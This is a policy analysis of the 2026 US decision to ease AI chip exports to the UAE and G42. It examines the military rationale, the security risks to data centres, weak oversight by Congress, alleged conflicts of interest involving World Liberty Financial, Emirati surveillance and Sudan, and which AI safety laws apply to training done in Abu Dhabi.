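In July BIS moved the UAE into the group of close partners and temporarily let G42 buy chips without a licence. BIS wrote in the Federal Register that the UAE had "played a key role advancing U.S. interests during Operation Epic Fury", but it did not describe that role. The UAE hosts American forces at Al Dhafra, but outsiders can't judge the value of its help without knowing what else it did.

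Besides the war, BIS's official case cites the UAE's designation as a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, its trade and investment ties with the US, and its export control system. BIS also says the new terms will equip the Emirati armed forces to support American interests, so its case includes expected future help as well as past help.

India's case partly supports the official account. India got similar export status in 2018, about two years after its designation, and the UAE got its status 22 months after its own, so the timing would not look unusual even without a war. But India had by then joined three of the four multilateral export control regimes, and the UAE belongs to none.

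Most of the UAE's other advantages existed before February 2026, when G42 was still working through individual licences, so the war best explains why Washington acted in July and went so far. Military support alone does not explain why it chose the UAE. Bahrain hosts the headquarters of the US Fifth Fleet and also came under attack, but BIS did not give it the same status. G42's April 2027 deadline suggests that officials still had doubts about the company.

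The military argument is strongest for the drones and other equipment that the rule makes easier to export, and weaker for G42's chips. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Journal that a good partner against Iran has not necessarily shown that it can keep a data centre secure.

### Does hosting American compute bring protection?

Neither the July rule nor the published terms of the campus agreement commits the US to defend the data centres. Major Defense Partner status concerns military cooperation and arms sales, and is not a defence treaty. President Trump made a clearer promise to Qatar on 29 September 2025, when he signed an executive order declaring that the US would treat an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to its own security. The US does not appear to have published a similar pledge for the UAE.

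Some people expect an informal commitment to develop anyway. American companies would have staff and billions of dollars of equipment at the campus, and a president might find it hard to leave them undefended. People who make a similar argument about Taiwan call its chip factories a "silicon shield". But the world has few substitutes for those factories, whereas the first phase in Abu Dhabi will have about a sixth of the computing power of one site in Tennessee. The US could lose that first phase without great harm, but would have more reason to defend five gigawatts of capacity that American companies depended on every day.

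The March strikes are evidence against relying on such a shield. Amazon's ownership did not deter Iran, and American forces in the region did not prevent the damage. The strikes were a hard test of deterrence, though, because the US was already fighting Iran and had little further retaliation to threaten. An attacker at peace with the US might be more cautious. An implied commitment is also dangerous for the US, because a decision to export chips could gradually become a reason to go to war without Congress ever debating it.

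### Does it make the host a target?

The IRGC said it attacked Amazon because the company supported the American military. The US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its work. Under the laws of war, an attacker may treat a civilian building as a military objective if its use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage. A data centre is therefore more exposed if it serves armed forces as well as civilians.

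But Iran also attacked Gulf states that hosted American forces, and it would probably have fired on the UAE even without American data centres there. RT en Español reports that Iran fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE, and only two Emirati data centres are known to have been hit directly. Hosting American compute seems to have added targets in the UAE rather than prompted the attack.

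The UAE could reduce the danger by keeping military work out of commercial buildings. One idea along these lines is to put sensitive data inside mountains. It could do little about the risk tied to ownership. TNW notes that whoever buys G42's clusters will inherit the physical risk. American buyers would have a stronger claim to US protection, but they would also make the company more clearly one of those Iran has threatened.

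## Political oversight, private interests and the host state's use of AI

Neither expanding the supply of American chips to the UAE nor informally promising to defend them requires a vote in Congress. Since July 2026, fewer US departments have had a formal say in the supply. This limited oversight worries critics because a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42 and MGX, reportedly bought almost half of a Trump family business. The Emirati government can also import advanced chips for its own ministries and armed forces, and the published rule sets no limits on using them for surveillance.

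### Who decides on a chip sale

Under a 1995 executive order, BIS refers ordinary export licence applications to the Departments of State, Energy and War (formerly Defense), which have 30 days to respond. If they disagree, a committee chaired by Commerce decides. A department that objects can appeal to a panel of assistant secretaries, then to the cabinet and finally to the president.

The Secretary of Commerce decides whether a company can join the UAE's list of approved entities. The decision is made within 30 days "in consultation with" the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, according to the Federal Register, but neither of them has a veto or a formal right of appeal. Marco Rubio, Secretary of State since January 2025, also became national security adviser that May, and while one person holds both posts, the Secretary of Commerce has to consult only one colleague. The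 War Department has no formal role, although some of the most serious allegations about G42 concern the Chinese military.

| | Ordinary chip licence | Place on the UAE list | Major arms sale to the UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Commerce, with State, War and Energy | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting two officials | State Department |
| Formal appeal by another department | Yes, up to the president | None in the rule | Not through the licence system |
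| What it covers | A set quantity for named users | Any quantity, until expiry or removal | A described package with an estimated price |
| What the public learns | Usually nothing | The company's name and what it may receive | Buyer, equipment and price |
| Role of Congress | Can ask for records | Can ask for records | Gets 30 days' notice and can vote |

BIS expects the July rule to remove about 50 licence applications a year, for all kinds of goods. One application can cover tens of thousands of chips, though, and each application gave other departments a chance to object. But the new procedure has advantages. Companies get an answer within about a month, and it is clear which official is responsible. The list is also public, whereas licences are normally confidential.

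BIS used its exemption from public-comment requirements to issue the July rule. It also classed the rule as "not significant", so the rule did not need the White House review that important regulations receive. The November 2026 chip rule also took effect immediately, but BIS invited comments on it for 60 days. BIS gave no reason in the July notice for promising MGX favourable treatment, and a similar invitation would have let outsiders ask for one.

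Much of the deal also remains unpublished. The two governments have announced the May 2025 framework but do not appear to have released its full text. The security conditions in G42's 2025 licence, the number of chips delivered so far and the terms on which G42 might "become" American are not public either.

### What Congress can demand or block

Congress has stronger rights to information about export-control decisions than to a say in them. Under the 2018 act, the Commerce Department must give export-control records, including licence applications, to a responsible committee if its chairman or senior minority member asks. The senior minority member can therefore obtain documents, but only the majority can usually compel a witness to appear. The committee must normally keep confidential material secret.

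On the day the July rule came out, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called for Commerce Secretary Lutnick and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler to testify about it, according to CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Kessler was already scheduled to appear before the House Foreign Affairs Committee the following week. Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense oversight of chip policy. The new Congress meets in January 2027, so its committees will have about three months to question officials before G42's approval expires.

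To overturn the rule, Congress would have to pass a joint resolution or another law, and the president could veto either. Congress could also attach conditions to the annual defence or spending bills, which are harder to veto. The rule is also hard to challenge in court, because the 2018 act exempts BIS's decisions from the usual form of judicial review.

Congress gets an earlier chance to object to arms sales. The State Department has to notify it of a large sale to the UAE 30 days in advance, and senators can force a vote on a resolution to block the sale. But the president can veto that resolution as well. Congress passed three such resolutions in 2019, covering sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and President Trump vetoed all of them. Congress has never stopped a sale this way.

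In May 2025 the State Department approved a $1.4 billion sale of helicopters and F-16 parts to the UAE. Senate Banking Democrats say it expedited the sale over the objections of senior members of Congress. Opponents forced a Senate vote the next month and lost. A similar procedure for chips would probably not have stopped the Abu Dhabi campus either, but it would have required the administration to publish and defend the chip quantities, and senators to vote.

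### The payments to World Liberty Financial

Donald Trump and his sons launched World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, in September 2024. The other founders include Steve Witkoff, who became the president's special envoy to the Middle East, and his sons. World Liberty sells tokens and issues USD1, a stablecoin (a token the issuer promises to exchange for one dollar).

Aryam Investment 1, a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon, reportedly agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty four days before the inauguration in January 2025. This account comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation that Senate Banking Democrats rely on. According to FintecDaily's *Circle 股东、孙宇晨先后起诉，特朗普家族加密生意 WLFI 争议不断* (2026), Eric Trump signed the agreement, and World Liberty reportedly had no product yet. The first instalment was $250 million, of which about $187 million went to Trump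 family entities and at least $31 million to entities linked to the Witkoffs.

The president's financial disclosure partly supports this account. According to Unchained's *The President Made $1 Billion From Crypto*, it lists more than $196 million in revenue from a stake in a stablecoin holding company, reportedly tied to an Abu Dhabi investment. Warren, citing the same disclosure, puts the president's gain from the deal at $263 million. The two figures may count different payments.

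The second transaction is larger, but the Trump family gets much less of the money. In March 2025 MGX announced a $2 billion investment in Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, and in May World Liberty announced that MGX would pay in USD1. The $2 billion goes to Binance, while World Liberty holds the dollars that back the tokens and can earn interest on those dollars until somebody redeems the tokens.

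At 4 per cent, $2 billion earns $80 million a year. Senate Banking Democrats cite a Bloomberg estimate that the Trump family's share is about $30 million a year. The newsletter writer Molly White cites a New Yorker estimate of $168 million by the end of the president's term, or roughly $45 million a year. Both estimates assume the money stays in USD1. Senate Banking Democrats also write that the transaction raised World Liberty's market capitalisation from $127 million to over $2.1 billion. The increase is almost exactly the size of MGX's payment, so these figures must describe the amount of USD1 in circulation, not the value of the company.

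G42, which needed American export licences, also shared senior staff with World Liberty, a business of the president's family. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's board after the 49 per cent purchase. Another G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser and kept his job at G42.

### The policy decisions that followed

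Senate Banking Democrats list ten policy actions between March 2025 and February 2026 that helped the UAE, and say these "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. The dates are well documented, but the motive is an inference. That inference would be weaker if people with no stake in World Liberty received similar treatment.

| Decision | Similar treatment for others |
|---|---|
| May 2025: Commerce announces the end of the AI Diffusion Rule | The rule's caps ended for about 120 countries |
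| May 2025: the Securities and Exchange Commission drops its case against Binance | It had already dropped most of its other crypto cases |
| October 2025: President Trump pardons Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao | He had pardoned the founders of another crypto exchange in March |
| November 2025: Commerce approves 35,000 chips for G42 | Saudi Arabia's Humain got the same approval that day |
| July 2026: BIS upgrades the UAE's export status and promises to favour MGX's applications | None |

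The July rule came after the Democrats' list ends. The other four decisions fit the administration's general support for chip exports and crypto companies, so it might well have made them without the payments. The Saudi comparison is imperfect because the Trump family has business interests in Saudi Arabia too. Some items on the Democrats' list are also weak. One is G42's announcement of its own security framework, which was not a US government decision. The Democrats' summary refers to "overturned convictions" of crypto companies, but the list contains only a dropped civil case and a pardon for one man, which does not overturn a conviction.

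The July rule is harder to explain in this way, because BIS named MGX, the company that had brought World Liberty its largest known piece of business. The Wall Street Journal had revealed the 49 per cent purchase in January 2026, so officials must have known how the promise to MGX would look. The UAE's help in the war with Iran could explain the country's new status, but not why MGX received a promise that other Emirati investors did not. One possible innocent reason is MGX's large holdings in American AI companies.

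CNBC correctly reported that the rule contains no evidence that the UAE's dealings with World Liberty influenced Commerce. But officials would be very unlikely to put such evidence in a regulation, so its absence is only weak evidence that there was no influence. The recommendations of BIS staff, and any messages between Witkoff, Sheikh Tahnoon's office and the Commerce Department, would be far more informative. If career officials had recommended favouring MGX for ordinary commercial reasons, the suspicion of influence would be much weaker.

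### Denials, lawsuits and findings

World Liberty and the White House deny any conflict of interest, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026). President Trump told an interviewer after the November 2026 midterm elections that he knew "nothing" about the company, according to Basis Desk's AI-generated news article *Trump Defends World Liberty Financial Stake, Denies Role* (2026). Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, has said that MGX chose to pay in USD1 and that Binance gave no favours.

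Under Secretary Helberg, speaking for the administration, told Congress in February 2026 that the accusation wrongly assumes the UAE got technology it could not otherwise have had. According to TNW, he said the United States wants to export AI chips. This is a good answer to the claim that the UAE bought access to chips as such, but a weaker one on timing, quantities and security conditions, where officials had more discretion. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some commentary on the July rule "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

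No court or official investigation appears to have found wrongdoing by any of the parties. J. Benjamin Greenberg, a shareholder of Circle, which issues a rival stablecoin, sued the president, World Liberty and Witkoff in October 2026. He argues that the two Emirati transactions broke the Constitution's ban on foreign gifts and took business from Circle. He wants the court to recover the gains and order the president to disclose any other foreign crypto payments. World Liberty responded that it follows all US laws, according to *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals* (Henderson, 2026).

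The Constitution's Foreign Emoluments Clause forbids federal officeholders to accept payments from a "King, Prince, or foreign State" without the consent of Congress. Similar lawsuits in President Trump's first term ended without a final ruling on what the clause covers, because he left office. CREW's *Donald Trump's violations of the Constitution's Emoluments Clauses*, a report by a campaign group, argues that he is violating the clause again. The plaintiff must show, among other things, that money from a sheikh's investment company counts as a payment from a prince or a state, and that Circle would otherwise have won MGX's business.

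Conflict-of-interest law is of limited use here because the criminal statute that keeps federal officials out of decisions affecting their own finances doesn't apply to the president. It does apply to officials such as Witkoff. World Liberty said in May 2025 that he was selling his entire interest, but according to White, he still had some financial interest that August. Crypto also makes payments harder to trace to a person. House Oversight Democrats' *Professionalized Corruption* (2026) points out that the public often can't see who is paying, and that crypto purchases have essentially no limit, whereas foreign buyers could spend only so much on hotel rooms.

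### Surveillance, the armed forces and Sudan

The Emirati government has used technology to spy on people before. Senate Banking Democrats cite press reports that, according to American intelligence agencies, it used a messaging app to track users' movements and conversations. The reports also say Peng Xiao ran the app before he led G42. In 2021, three former American intelligence and military employees agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle US charges over hacking work for an Emirati company that served the government.

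Surveillance needs far less computing power than the campus would provide. If each of the UAE's 11 million residents talks on the phone for 20 minutes a day, and one H100 can transcribe 100 hours of speech in an hour, about 1,500 H100s could transcribe every call. That is 0.6 per cent of the estimated capacity of the campus's first phase. Emirati organisations had about that many advanced chips before the campus existed. Refusing the campus would therefore not have prevented mass surveillance, although more chips would make it easier to analyse video and search years of records.

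The armed forces are another likely user, and BIS has approved them by name. Washington plainly intends some military use, since BIS wants Emirati forces to support American interests in the region. Such use is more troubling where American and Emirati aims differ, as in Sudan.

Members of Congress who opposed the May 2025 arms sale cited credible reports that the UAE supplies weapons to the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group in Sudan's civil war. More than 150,000 people have died in the war, according to Senate Banking Democrats. The US government determined in January 2025 that the group had committed genocide. The UAE denies arming the group. Sudan took the UAE to the International Court of Justice, which dismissed the case in May 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the facts.

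No public evidence appears to connect American AI chips in the UAE with the war in Sudan or with the surveillance of dissidents. A government that wanted to help an armed group could use AI to analyse drone footage or satellite images, and a few dozen chips would be enough. Weapons, fuel and money probably matter much more to Sudan's Rapid Support Forces than such analysis would.

### What binds the Emirati government

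The government's approval has no expiry date, unlike G42's. Approval does not override the restrictions in Part 744 of the EAR, according to the Federal Register. Part 744 restricts uses such as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and users such as organisations on the Entity List. BIS did lift some of the restrictions on missile-related uses when it moved the UAE out of Group D:4.

A ministry would also need permission to pass its chips to an unapproved Emirati company or send them to Sudan, which is under a US arms embargo. But it could keep the chips in Abu Dhabi and pass on only the results of its analysis. The July rule has no specific provision against that, or against domestic surveillance and ordinary military use.

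Since 2020, BIS has normally considered human rights when reviewing licence applications for most kinds of controlled goods. An approved ministry does not have to apply, so BIS does not carry out this review. The UAE government can also now use Strategic Trade Authorization for goods that the US controls for crime-control reasons, including some police equipment. Buyers of American arms face stricter terms. They may use the arms only for purposes such as self-defence and internal security, and they need US consent to pass them on.

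Private contracts fill part of this gap. Microsoft's agreement with G42 includes standards for responsible AI, and an American cloud company can suspend a customer that breaks its terms. Neither gives much control over a ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own servers.

### How a breach would come to light

Exporters must keep records for five years and report many shipments electronically, so BIS can find out which ministry received a chip, but those records do not show what the ministry did with it. G42's common operating picture covers clusters that G42 owns and uses, and there is no public sign of a similar system for the government's own chips.

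A case from Israel suggests that journalists may find a breach before the cloud operator does. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated and cut off some of the unit's services the following month. An American operator can act quickly once it knows about a problem, but it might not look inside a government customer's data without a reason.

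Reporters and human rights groups have much less freedom in the UAE than in Israel. An engineer who spoke out in the UAE would risk prison, and a foreign employee could also lose the right to live there. Evidence would more likely come from former staff abroad, American intelligence or, for Sudan, United Nations investigators. The Commerce Department could rely less on such sources by requiring ministries to accept inspections to stay on the list.

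### Whose AI safety rules apply in Abu Dhabi?

Laws on the safety of advanced AI models mostly apply based on who develops a model or where it is offered, rather than where the data centre is. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The act does not exempt training abroad, so OpenAI, a San Francisco company, should have the same duties for a model it trains in Abu Dhabi as for one it trains in the US. OpenAI must publish a safety framework and normally report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury.

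The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that a company offers in the EU, wherever it trained them. Its code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, treats the theft of model weights as a serious incident in itself and in many cases calls for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models. A model that G42 trained and supplied only to Emirati ministries would probably fall outside both the Californian and the European rules. The UAE has published AI principles but does not appear to have a comparable law on advanced models.

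US export rules add little now that BIS has dropped its general control on model weights. A Commerce Department letter restricting a particular model would not by itself create a system for testing models or reporting accidents.

Outside evaluators usually test a model over a network, so the location of the servers, whether Texas or Abu Dhabi, makes little difference to them. They would need special access to test a version adapted for an Emirati ministry, or to check whether somebody could steal the weights from the data centre. A Californian regulator can demand documents from OpenAI but can't enter a data centre in Abu Dhabi without Emirati consent.

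No published term of the campus agreement gives evaluators access or requires G42 to report safety incidents. OpenAI could put both requirements into its lease, which it had reportedly not signed as of September. G42 has two finished buildings to fill, so OpenAI is in a good position to ask for these terms.
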